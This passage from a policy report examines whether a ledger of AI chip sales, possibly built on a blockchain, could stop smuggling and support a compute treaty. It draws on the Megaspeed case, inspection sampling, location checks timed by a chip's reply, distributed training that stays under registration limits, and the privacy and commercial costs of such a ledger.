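The shipping company Maersk and the technology company IBM used a blockchain on a much larger scale. Their TradeLens platform, launched in 2018, let shipping lines, ports and customs authorities share documents and track containers. According to IBM's *CMA CGM and MSC Complete TradeLens Integration and Join as Foundation Carriers* (2020), it had more than 175 member organisations by October 2020 and covered nearly half of the world's ocean container cargo. It had recorded 30 million shipments and 1.5 billion events, such as a container's arrival at a port. Ten million AI chips with ten events each would add up to only 100 million events, so a chip ledger shouldn't be too big for the technology.

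Two of Maersk's largest rivals, MSC and CMA CGM, joined that month and agreed to act as validators, which check entries on the blockchain. Connecting their systems had taken more than a year. Just over two years later, in November 2022, Maersk (2022) announced that the platform would close. It said TradeLens worked but had not won industry-wide cooperation or enough business to support itself.

The Maritime Executive's *Maersk and IBM Abandon Blockchain TradeLens Platform* reports analysts' view that the shipping industry was slow to adopt new technology and wary of a product partly owned by a competitor. If they are right, letting rivals help check the entries didn't make the platform seem neutral. A chip ledger controlled by a US company or agency might meet the same suspicion in China, whatever software it used. The comparison is limited because TradeLens had to attract paying customers,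 while governments could require chip owners to report. According to Blockworks' *IBM, Maersk Snuff Blockchain Project Due to Lack of Interest*, TradeLens used Hyperledger Fabric, the same open-source framework as SLAFKA, so it is harder to blame the closure on untested software.

### Prescription drugs

American drug companies do have a legal duty to trace their products under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013, which requires a unique code on each package of most prescription drugs and an electronic way to follow packages between companies. Before the final requirements took effect, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) invited companies to test different methods. The *Drug Supply Chain Security Act Pilot Project Program Final Program Report* (2023) says that the FDA chose 20 of 38 proposals and that the companies ran the pilots at their own expense between May 2019 and June 2020.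 The FDA stressed that it wasn't endorsing any of the technologies.

Several of the pilots used blockchains. One of them, MediLedger, included two dozen organisations, among them Pfizer, Walmart and FedEx. Pharmaceutical Outsourcing's *US Pharmaceutical Supply Chain Companies to submit MediLedger DSCSA Pilot Project Report* reports its conclusion that a blockchain could meet the law's requirements. IBM, KPMG, Merck and Walmart also judged their pilot a success, but IBM's *FDA DSCSA Blockchain Interoperability Pilot Report* called uniting the industry "a formidable challenge".

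TraceLink's *FDA Pilot Project Program* was less positive. TraceLink spent six months working with manufacturers, wholesalers, pharmacies and hospitals. It concluded that no single technology was a "silver bullet" and that companies would use a mixture of systems. The harder job was getting them all to use common standards and mean the same thing by the same data. None of these firms was neutral, since IBM sold blockchain software and TraceLink sold supply-chain software and tracing services. Most drug companies now send tracing records to their trading partners in a standard format instead of writing them to a shared blockchain.

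Drug tracing works without a complete central ledger because each company keeps its own records, and investigators can ask every company in the chain to help reconstruct a package's history. This protects commercial information and avoids arguments about who should host a database. The same system would work badly for chip enforcement, because if a shell company closed after one shipment, its part of the history would be lost. Chip owners would have to report each sale to someone else when it happened.

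### Tracing integrated circuits

Engineers have also proposed blockchains for ordinary integrated circuits, mainly to keep counterfeit or worn-out parts out of aircraft, weapons and other equipment. In a typical design, the maker records a circuit's manufacturing fingerprint on the blockchain, and each owner adds the next sale. The final buyer tests the circuit and compares its fingerprint with the record, because a sales record alone can describe a genuine part while the buyer is holding a fake.

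Those systems depend on buyers wanting to know whether a part is genuine. The buyer of a smuggled AI chip may already know that it is genuine and would rather nobody tested it. A chip ledger could also use fingerprints and sales records, but inspectors would have to test the chips, or the maker would have to require a test before providing repairs and software updates.

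## Would the ledger show where the chips really are?

There are three ways a ledger of AI chip sales can fail to show where the chips really are: someone can make a false entry, the owner can move the chips after they are recorded correctly, and some computing power can stay out of the ledger because nobody had to record it. Inspections and location checks can expose false or outdated entries, but an inspector who works from the ledger won't find chips that were never on it.

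A false entry can look ordinary. In the Super Micro case, a ledger would have listed the owner as a company that prosecutors allege was a sham, according to Fortune (2026). Customs papers can mislead too. In May 2025, a Shanghai company received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia labelled as "storage chassis", the casings of storage servers. Each unit cost $264,108, which is too much for a casing but about right for a server full of H100 or H200 chips, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

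A correct ledger entry goes out of date when the chips are moved. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors. The smuggler then shipped them to China. Until then, every entry in a ledger could have been correct. Singapore's government had a similar problem in March 2025 while investigating servers that had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. The minister K. Shanmugam said the authorities did not know for certain whether Malaysia was the final destination (Fortune, 2025).

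### What a ledger would have shown about Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is one of the two cases that make up most of the alleged smuggling Epoch AI counted. It is a neocloud, a cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. It split off from the Chinese gaming company 7Road in 2023, set up in Singapore and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records to work out what Megaspeed had bought. By November 2025, the company had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including 136,000 GPUs, according to an account of Bloomberg's findings on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. More than half came from Nvidia's Blackwell line, the generation after the H100 and H200.

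Nvidia may not have sold all of this directly to Megaspeed, because it sells most of its data-centre GPUs through distributors, server makers and other partners, as Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products, mostly from the US branch of a Chinese company already under US sanctions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told two House committees on 1 December 2026 that he did not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*.

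US officials suspect that Megaspeed sent some of the chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal inquiry. A joint statement in November 2026 announced no charges against the company (Business Today, *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*). On 23 November, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk" of diversion (Eastland and Diaz, *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*).

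Officials in the region disagree about where the hardware went. An unnamed Indonesian official told The Straits Times that police had found racks but no GPUs on Megaspeed premises, and that investigators believed much of the company's hardware had gone to China (*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026). Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that any of it had left the country (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*).

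Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. In November 2026, it said it had hired an American law firm to inventory its GPUs. Thairath reported that Nvidia said its own review had found no diversion and that inspections had accounted for all the chips on site. In late October 2026, Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one" of its GPUs that Megaspeed had deployed. By 1 December, he was saying only that Megaspeed had not diverted chips "to the best of my knowledge". Representative Gregory Meeks said after the hearing that Huang now accepted that some Nvidia chips had reached China, according to Ng, in *Five takeaways from Jensen Huang's 11-hour questioning in Washington*. This is a lawmaker's account of Huang's position, and it doesn't link those chips to Megaspeed.

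The strongest reason to suspect Megaspeed is the gap between the number of chips it imported and the number installed in its data centres. When Nvidia's staff visited those data centres, they saw only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs. An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that the company had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. A ledger would have given the visitors the serial number of every chip Megaspeed was supposed to have, but they couldn't have used it to determine whether a missing chip was in a Malaysian warehouse or a Chinese data centre.

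With a ledger, officials would also have had those numbers without asking Nvidia. Commerce had to request Megaspeed's sales records from the company in May 2025. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that BIS staff later needed a senior official to send or approve their requests to Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. BIS says it enforces the rules "strictly by the book".

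Better records don't help if nobody acts on them. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list in June 2025, but shipping records show that more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026. This is according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm on its own block*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation. Nvidia says the block remains in place but has not explained the shipments. A ledger could have flagged each delivery automatically if it had linked the subsidiary to its parent and if Nvidia's partners had been required to check it before shipping.

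Megaspeed also lost space at its largest site, in Malaysia. The landlord, Bridge Data Centres, reassigned all 68.4 megawatts it had reserved for Megaspeed to another cloud company, according to ServerNews' *Bridge Data Centres выгнала из своих ЦОД сингапурское ИИ-неооблако Megaspeed*. Reporters had seen Nvidia servers at Bridge's sites the previous autumn, and it is unclear where those servers are now. If Megaspeed moved them to another building, no chip changed owner, so a ledger that records only sales would have no new entry.

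### The rack in Shanghai

One server rack shows more precisely how a ledger could help. In November 2026, Bloomberg found the serial number of a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell chips, in Chinese loan documents. A company had offered the rack as collateral for a 96 million yuan loan (about $14 million). The rack was in a Shanghai data centre with ties to Megaspeed's founder, although Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed had sent it there.

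Reporters typed the number into a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had built the rack. Gigabyte at first refused to name the buyer or give the date of sale. On 30 November, it said it had shipped the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 as a sample, with the required export permits and an agreement not to resell it to restricted destinations. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte still did not name the customer but had asked the customer for an explanation.

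With a ledger, an official could have looked up the customer's name within minutes, but investigators would still have needed to find out who moved the rack. The lookup would also have required a serial number, which investigators had only because a borrower had listed it for a bank. Another company disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips at the same site but gave no serial numbers, so a ledger would have been much less useful for tracing those.

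| Event | What a sales ledger would show |
|---|---|
| Megaspeed imports 136,000 GPUs | Serial numbers and sellers, if resellers reported their sales |
| Its subsidiary receives hardware after Nvidia's block | The deliveries, if the ledger linked the two companies |
| Nvidia's staff see only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs | Which chips to ask for, but not where they are |
| Megaspeed loses its largest site | Nothing, if it keeps the servers |
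| A rack turns up in Shanghai | The first buyer, but not the route |
| Customers in China rent Megaspeed's chips | Nothing, unless the ledger covers rentals |

### Checking a random sample

As in the audit of Birch, a random sample is enough to reveal that chips are missing. If 2 per cent of a large company's declared chips are gone, 150 random checks have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.98^150) of finding at least one missing chip.

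The same 150 checks work almost equally well for a company with 10,000 chips and one with 136,000, because the number of checks needed depends mainly on the share of chips that is missing. For a 95 per cent chance of finding a gap, that number is roughly three divided by the missing share.

| Share of declared chips missing | Random checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 2 per cent | About 150 |
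| 0.2 per cent | About 1,500 |
| 0.1 per cent | About 3,000 |

A few checks are therefore enough to catch a smuggler who has taken a large part of a delivery. Verifying a treaty is harder, because a gap of 0.1 per cent in the world's stock could supply a serious training run, and detecting one that small takes 3,000 checks. That is not many for an international inspectorate, but it would have to sample chips from every owner in the world, including those in countries that might refuse its inspectors entry.

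To find missing chips, an inspector must draw serial numbers from the ledger and ask to see those chips. Picking chips from the racks in a data centre reveals little about missing ones, because the sample can include only chips that are present. If half of Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs had been absent, ten serial numbers drawn at random from a complete ledger would have revealed a gap with 99.9 per cent probability. Huang has said that Nvidia "repeatedly tested and sampled data centers around the world and found no diversion". How much weight that deserves depends on how Nvidia chose its samples.

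The owner must also present all the chips for inspection at about the same time. Otherwise, it could show some at one site and then drive them to the next to be counted again.

Honest companies will sometimes fail the test. If 0.5 per cent of a company's chips are away for unrecorded repairs, 150 checks have about a 53 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. A missing chip should therefore lead to questions and a larger sample rather than an immediate penalty. Inspectors could also require owners to record repairs within a day or two, which would make these failures less common.

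A successful inspection shows only that the chips were there that day. The smuggler with 2,400 chips in Malaysia could have passed a full count and shipped them the following week. Frequent, unpredictable visits would make smuggling riskier, but they need staff. The *New York Times* found that only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on global trade compliance.

### Timing a chip's reply

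Location verification lets officials check chips between visits. A landmark server, which is a computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number to sign and times the reply. GPS would work poorly because its signals are too weak inside data centres and easy to fake, as Transformer explains.

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, so the limit is about 1,000 kilometres if the whole route is fibre. The chip is usually nearer than the limit, since cable detours, network equipment and the time the chip needs to sign all add to the delay.

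A cautious inspector would use the 1,500-kilometre limit, since radio links can carry signals faster than fibre. A circle of that radius around Singapore doesn't reach mainland China, but one around Bangkok includes part of southern China, so the inspector would need a faster reply or a server further south. Several landmark servers can narrow the chip's possible location to the area where their circles overlap.

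An owner can easily add delay by making the chip wait before it answers, but can't remove delay, because the signal has to make the journey and nobody can sign the random number before it arrives. Even at the speed of light, a signal takes about 25 milliseconds to get from Kuala Lumpur to Shanghai and back. A chip in Malaysia can therefore seem to be in Shanghai, but not the reverse.

A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply may only mean that the network is busy. A sensible rule would therefore give the owner a few days to produce a fast reply and require an inspection if they couldn't. CNAS recommends such country-level checks partly because they reveal only a chip's maximum distance from a server, not what the chip is computing.

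Stored chips can't reply because they have no power or network connection. A chip that doesn't reply could be in a warehouse, broken, or running in China on a network cut off from the internet. That would have mattered with Megaspeed, since Nvidia said it had checked warehouses as well as data centres. A ledger could let owners declare chips as stored, but inspectors would have to visit the warehouse and test a sample. It would still be a useful warning if many chips stopped replying at once.

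The checks also depend on each chip's key staying secret, and CNAS warns that manufacturers don't usually design commercial security features to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware.

Running the system would probably cost little. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that it would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, much less than the price of Megaspeed's imports. The institute's researchers thought the software update might cost Nvidia less than $1 million. American technology trade groups called the proposed tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked Congress to have their feasibility studied first.

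Experts disagree about how soon location checks could work. Some critics say that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years, but one estimate from the institute suggests that existing chips might be ready in six months. Researchers have already demonstrated the technique on Nvidia's H100, which supports the shorter estimate for recent chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* argues that owners can't add location checks to a chip already in use unless it has suitable firmware, the built-in software that controls it. Many older chips would therefore need physical inspections for as long as they remained useful.

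### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that can report where its chips are. It introduced the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, in 2025 to help data-centre operators monitor temperature, power use and faults. Operators could choose whether to install it, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling. Nvidia said the software could not disable a GPU or change how it worked.

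NVIDIA (2026) made the tool generally available in May. The operator installs a small program on each server that sends an inventory of the GPUs and data about their condition to Nvidia's cloud service. Anyone can inspect the program's source code. The tool works with the H100 generation and the two that followed, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. On the two newer generations, it also supports attestation, a chip's cryptographically signed proof of its identity and state, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

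On 30 November 2026, a week after Megaspeed's blacklisting, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to install Fleet Intelligence. The companies are meant to use it to show BIS which chips they have and where. Nvidia also promised to inspect customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that Nvidia did not specify penalties for companies that failed to comply, give a timetable, or explain how it would verify a location during an audit.

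Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone imported. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. 100,000 GPUs would be a little under 0.5 per cent of that stock if they were all H100s, or about 1 per cent if they were all Blackwell chips, which are more than twice as fast. The share may well be lower now, because companies have installed many more chips since then.

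Coverage among neoclouds is higher but still small. Nvidia expects its neocloud partners to have eight gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, up from three a year earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Stocks Jump Overnight On Nvidia’s Blowout Q2*. Zawya's *NVIDIA unlocks AI compute at scale* reports that one planned campus in Indonesia would use 360 megawatts for up to 170,000 GPUs. At that rate, eight gigawatts could run almost 3.8 million GPUs, and 100,000 GPUs would be less than 3 per cent of that total. The comparison is rough because the eight gigawatts include American neoclouds and some of the 100,000 GPUs may belong to other kinds of company.

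The new rule should raise those shares, and it covers the type of company that Megaspeed was. It doesn't cover a distributor, a property company acting as a front or a customer that buys one rack as a sample. Nobody running smuggled chips in Shanghai would choose to install the software. Nvidia could notice that chips sold to a neocloud had never reported in, but only if it had the serial number of every chip sold to that neocloud, including those sold by distributors. A sales ledger would provide those numbers, so Fleet Intelligence and a ledger would work better together than either would alone.

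### Chips that never enter the ledger

If a ledger began in 2027, millions of chips would already be in use. Manufacturers could fill in part of the history from their own records, as Gigabyte did when it traced the Shanghai rack. Owners could then declare the chips they still had, and officials could compare the two lists. But resales and scrapped chips would leave gaps. If an owner said it had sold 500 chips to a company that no longer exists, it might be telling the truth or hiding the chips.

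Many of the missing records would concern small deals. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or an average of $268,000 each, roughly the price of one server. Reconstructing thousands of such sales would take a lot of work for each chip found.

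Chinese manufacturers would have no reason to report to an American register. This gap doesn't matter for export control, but it would be serious under a treaty. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* puts the speed of Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 60 per cent of an H100's for a common type of calculation. Around 170 unrecorded Ascend chips could therefore supply as much raw computing power as 100 H100s, though software and networking also affect how well they train a model. Transformer reported in 2025 that China was trying to triple its AI chip production the following year, so the number of chips outside an American ledger could grow quickly.

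Even when every chip is on the ledger and in the right place, customers in another country can rent its computing power. The *New York Times* found that Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to serve customers in China over the internet, which was not necessarily illegal. The *Financial Times* reported that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was Megaspeed's largest customer, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Megaspeed has denied renting computing power to Chinese entities, while Nvidia has said its cloud services were authorised under export rules. Alibaba denies ever diverting restricted chips.

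If the *Financial Times* is right, an accurate ledger would have listed Megaspeed as the owner and Malaysia as the location, and shown nothing about Alibaba. Timing the chips' replies wouldn't have helped, because the chips would have been where Megaspeed said they were. Officials would need the rental records that OHGOOD proposed collecting, along with checks on who was behind each customer. New US rules on remote access, in force since November 2026, deal with this problem separately from chip sales.

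### Training on many small sites

Distributed training can keep every site below a registration limit. With a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of a model for a number of steps. The sites then share compressed summaries of their changes, combine the results and continue. Because they exchange data only occasionally, they can use connections thousands of times slower than those inside a data centre.

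*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, by Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates what it would cost to train a large model this way without registering any site. Rahman used the strictest proposal he could find, which would require registering any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. He assumed ordinary internet speeds and allowed up to about two years for training. The simulator measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it needs.

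| Size of training run | Sites | Chips in total | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations, the limit in the strict proposal | 2 | 32 H100s | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 operations, a threshold in the EU's AI Act | 34 | 544 GH200s | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model | 625 | 31,250 A100s | $441 million |
| 10^26 operations, a threshold in California's AI law | 4,706 | 75,296 H100s | $3.8 billion |

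The simulator estimates that the 34-site example would be about 37 per cent as efficient as a single cluster. The sites are also too small to hold a model of the ideal size, so the result would be worse than you would expect from the number of operations. But $31 million is not much for a large AI company or a government.

A sales ledger could catch some of what a register of clusters would miss. Each of the 34 sites would stay under the limit, but a complete sales ledger would list all 544 of their chips. If one company had bought them, the total would be obvious. If several shell companies had, investigators would at least have their names and could look for common owners. This advantage would largely disappear if the ledger exempted purchases of eight chips or fewer, as Fist and Grunewald suggested. A developer could then buy all 544 chips in 68 exempt purchases.

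Older hardware is harder to deal with. The simulator's cheapest way to match Llama 3.1's training run uses 31,250 A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020. Many A100s were sold before any ledger existed. They have a lot of memory for their speed, which lets each site hold a bigger model while staying below a limit based on speed alone. A company could also use them to supplement its registered chips.

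Rahman recommends that governments also require registration of clusters with more memory than 16 H100s. He estimates that this would force an evader to use about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and raise the cost of a secret training run of 10^25 operations by roughly half. Every extra site would need equipment and staff, which would create more purchase records to trace and more people who might report the project.

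The cost estimates are less certain than they look. They rely on published experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and the larger scenarios extrapolate to up to 250 times as many. Some scenarios also use about 100 times as much computation as the largest published run of this kind. Rahman also assumed that the developer had enough good training data and could avoid discovery for a long time. He considers it well established that spread-out training can exceed existing and proposed limits, but he is much less sure of the cost above 10^26 operations.

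He rates a chip registry with location verification as highly effective against companies and other private groups, and moderately effective against states. The ratings are his judgement, since nobody has yet built such a system. The lower rating for states seems reasonable, because a government could make its own chips, keep inspectors out and punish anyone who told them where to look.

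## What would the ledger reveal about buyers and sellers?

A ledger detailed enough to expose smugglers would also reveal information about honest buyers and sellers. How much it revealed would depend on which chips it covered, whether it recorded rentals and locations, and who could read it.

### Gamers, students and small firms

Most people would never appear in the ledger. Data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of the advanced chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Shavit left gaming processors out of his directory, and Fist and Grunewald suggested exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer.

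US lawmakers have moved in the same direction. The *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) defined the chips it covered by their export-control category, which can include powerful gaming cards, though the Commerce Department could narrow the list. A later version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), does not direct Commerce to require security measures for chips that aren't designed or marketed for AI data centres, but it does not forbid Commerce from doing so.

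Gaming cards are also getting faster. The US has controlled exports of Nvidia's RTX 4090, a card for home computers, since 2023 because of its computing power, and workshops in China have refitted such cards for AI servers. If a ledger kept the same speed threshold for ten years, it could end up recording people who buy cards to play games, including teenagers.

An entry for an individual would show that a named person owned equipment worth tens of thousands of dollars, and might include their address. In 2020, hackers stole the names, postal addresses and phone numbers of about 272,000 customers of a French company that makes devices for storing cryptocurrency. Some later received threats, or fake devices in the post. A government could also use a list of private owners to find people who run AI models at home to keep their questions private.

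### What a competitor could work out

Companies would lose more from disclosure than individuals, because they buy most of the chips and their purchases reflect their plans. Suppose an AI company called Larch receives 50,000 H100s between March and May. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second in a number format commonly used for training, and a large training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, Larch's new chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

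A rival that could read the ledger could therefore estimate how large Larch's next model could be. If Larch needed two months to connect the chips, three to train the model and a few weeks to test it, the rival could expect a launch towards the end of the year. It could bring forward its own launch or try to hire Larch's engineers before then.

The rival might guess wrong, since Larch may want the chips to serve existing customers. The largest AI companies already reveal a lot by announcing their data centres, and anyone can buy satellite photographs of the construction. A ledger would add the exact number, type and delivery date of the chips. It would probably harm a smaller company more, because there are no public photographs of its server room.

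A ledger that recorded rentals would expose cloud companies' contracts to their competitors and customers. Suppose it shows that Ash, the cloud company from the earlier audit, has rented 4,000 of its 6,000 chips to Larch until the end of June. Another cloud company would know to approach Larch in May, and Larch would know how heavily Ash depends on its business. A ledger that recorded only sales would keep the contract private, but it would also miss customers like those who allegedly rented Megaspeed's chips from China.

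The ledger would reveal chipmakers' sales week by week. At $40,000 a chip, an investor who saw 50,000 unexpected sales before Nvidia published its results would know of $2 billion in revenue that the market didn't know about. Rival chipmakers could also watch each other's sales and compete less on price, which is why competition authorities dislike companies sharing such figures.

Some of this information is already for sale. Bloomberg reconstructed Megaspeed's purchases from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. But finding those records and piecing them together took work, and a ledger would put the information in one place.

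### Armies and intelligence agencies

The record of a military purchase could reveal a new programme, its size and its start date. Intelligence agencies sometimes buy equipment through front companies, and the checks on true ownership that OHGOOD proposes for catching smugglers would expose those companies too. Recording rentals would expose an agency that used a commercial cloud company.

An export ledger can leave out many of the chips American agencies use, since they presumably keep most of them inside the United States. Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to apply its requirements to chips there. The ledger would still expose allied armies and intelligence services that import American chips.

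A treaty can't easily exempt military chips, because a government could hide a forbidden training run by calling it military. But rivals can exchange serial numbers without publishing them, as long as both still want the treaty. Under New START, the United States and Russia gave each missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier and exchanged databases every six months, while the public saw mainly totals. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Missiles are a simpler case in one respect, because no private company was keeping them secret from a competitor.

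### One list of valuable sites

If the ledger recorded locations, thieves, spies and saboteurs could use it to find the buildings with the most chips. OHGOOD would publish the register by default. There is precedent for this, since the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes the locations of its members' nuclear reactors, but chips are much easier to steal. One server with eight AI chips is worth more than $250,000 and fits in a van.

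Keeping the list secret would deter casual thieves, but foreign intelligence services would try to steal it. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. Those records were confidential, and storing them in one place had made them worth stealing. The ledger's keeper could reduce the damage from a theft by storing locations separately from ownership, or by recording only the country, which is all an export official needs for a first check.

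### What a blockchain makes worse

Because every keeper of a blockchain holds a copy, hackers have more targets. If, for illustration, each of seven keepers had a 5 per cent chance of a serious breach in a year, and the breaches were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 30 per cent (1 − 0.95^7). A permissioned blockchain can show different members different records, as the nuclear prototype SLAFKA did, but then fewer members can check each entry.

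Pseudonyms wouldn't hide buyers and sellers for long. Suppose the ledger shows that account K7 received 50,000 H100s in ten deliveries one spring. If a company then announces a cluster of 50,000 H100s, anyone can guess that it owns K7 and look up all the account's earlier and later transfers. Investigators trace bitcoin in a similar way. In 2022, the US Department of Justice seized about $3.6 billion of bitcoin stolen from the exchange Bitfinex after following the transfers on the public blockchain.

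Larch could use a new pseudonym for each purchase, but auditors would then need a separate list linking the pseudonyms to add up what Larch owned. That list would be as sensitive as the original names. Delivery dates and quantities might still identify Larch.

A leak from a blockchain would also be harder to contain. The operator of an ordinary database can delete an old address or a wrongly recorded name, but a correction on a blockchain leaves the original on every member's computer.

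### The right to erasure

EU law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, which is hard to reconcile with a ledger designed to keep every record permanently. Companies don't have this right, so Larch couldn't demand that its purchases be erased. But a sole trader might be able to demand erasure, as might the warehouse worker who signs for a delivery or a person whom the ledger names as a company's true owner.

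The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data-protection authorities, published draft guidance on personal data in blockchains in April 2025 and adopted the final version in July 2026. *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) advises organisations not to put personal data on a blockchain as readable text, encrypted text or a hash. Encrypted personal data is still personal data, and encryption that is safe now may be breakable before the blockchain is retired. An organisation can't excuse a failure to delete an entry by saying that deletion is technically impossible. If it didn't plan for deletion at the start, it might have to delete the whole blockchain.

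The EDPB prefers that organisations keep personal data in an ordinary database and put only a proof of it on the blockchain, such as a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the data without revealing it, or a hash made with a secret key. To erase somebody, the organisation has to delete the data, the key and any other records that would identify them, so that nobody can connect what remains on the blockchain to that person.

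That would work for a chip ledger, but it weakens the argument for a blockchain. Officials would read the names in a conventional database, which somebody would have to host. The blockchain would only show whether anyone had altered the names, and the daily hashes described earlier could also do that.

The EDPB also tells organisations to favour permissioned blockchains and, if a permissioned one is unsuitable, to ask whether they need a blockchain at all. Some commenters on the draft claimed that it would ban public blockchains. In its report on the consultation, EDPB (2026) defended the preference, arguing that a permissioned blockchain makes it easier to settle who is responsible for what.

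European law could allow a compulsory ledger. Legislators can restrict people's rights if the restriction is necessary, proportionate and clearly defined, and the EDPB cites inventories of assets such as real estate as a possible example. The EU could presumably pass a similar law for AI chips. The EDPB adds that a law requiring a blockchain should define how public the records may be.

EU rules on sending personal data abroad would also complicate sharing the ledger with China, since they would apply to any Chinese keeper's copy. In 2025, Ireland's data-protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly for letting staff in China access European users' data without adequate protection. Keeping people's names off the shared copy would avoid most of this problem. Huizenga's text addresses similar conflicts with American rules by directing Commerce to propose how its rules could work in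 countries with privacy or data-localisation laws.

### Protection without new cryptography

Governments have long collected secrets from companies and from each other. They have several existing ways to limit the harm this can cause, though each has weaknesses.

**Size thresholds** can exempt small buyers from reporting. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a factory declares its production of phosgene, an industrial chemical once used as a poison gas, only above 30 tonnes a year, so an ordinary laboratory needn't report a flask of it. But people can split their transactions to stay below a threshold. When American banks had to report large cash deposits, money launderers made smaller ones, and in 1986 Congress made it a crime to split deposits to avoid the reports. A chip ledger could add up each buyer's purchases over a year, but somebody would have to keep records of the small ones.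 OHGOOD proposes recording only the shop's order number and the fact that the chip has gone to a low-risk owner. The buyer's name stays with the shop unless investigators later find the chip somewhere suspicious.

Covering only data-centre chips would protect nearly all consumers. It could miss refitted gaming cards, a gap that matters more for a treaty than for export enforcement. A regulator would have to review the definition every year or so and raise the speed threshold as ordinary computers improved.

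**Access by rank** lets some officials see more than others. A customs officer might learn only whether a chip's serial number is on the missing list, while an investigator with a case could see who owns the chip. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes how American laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens must tell the government who has access to the pathogens and how the laboratories guard them. US law keeps much of that information from the public.

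The EU went further and opened its registers of companies' true owners to everyone. In 2022, its highest court struck down general public access as too serious an intrusion on privacy. The EU now gives access to journalists and others who can show a legitimate interest. OHGOOD's public register would conflict with that ruling if it named the people behind each company. Ranks offer little protection against an insider who misuses a high rank or a hacker who steals a high-ranking user's password.

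**Delayed publication** protects secrets that matter only for a short time. Large American investment managers have up to 45 days after each quarter to publish many of their shareholdings, which gives them some time to trade before others copy them. A year's delay would hide Larch's launch date, but it would still reveal the location of a data centre that Larch planned to use for 20 years.

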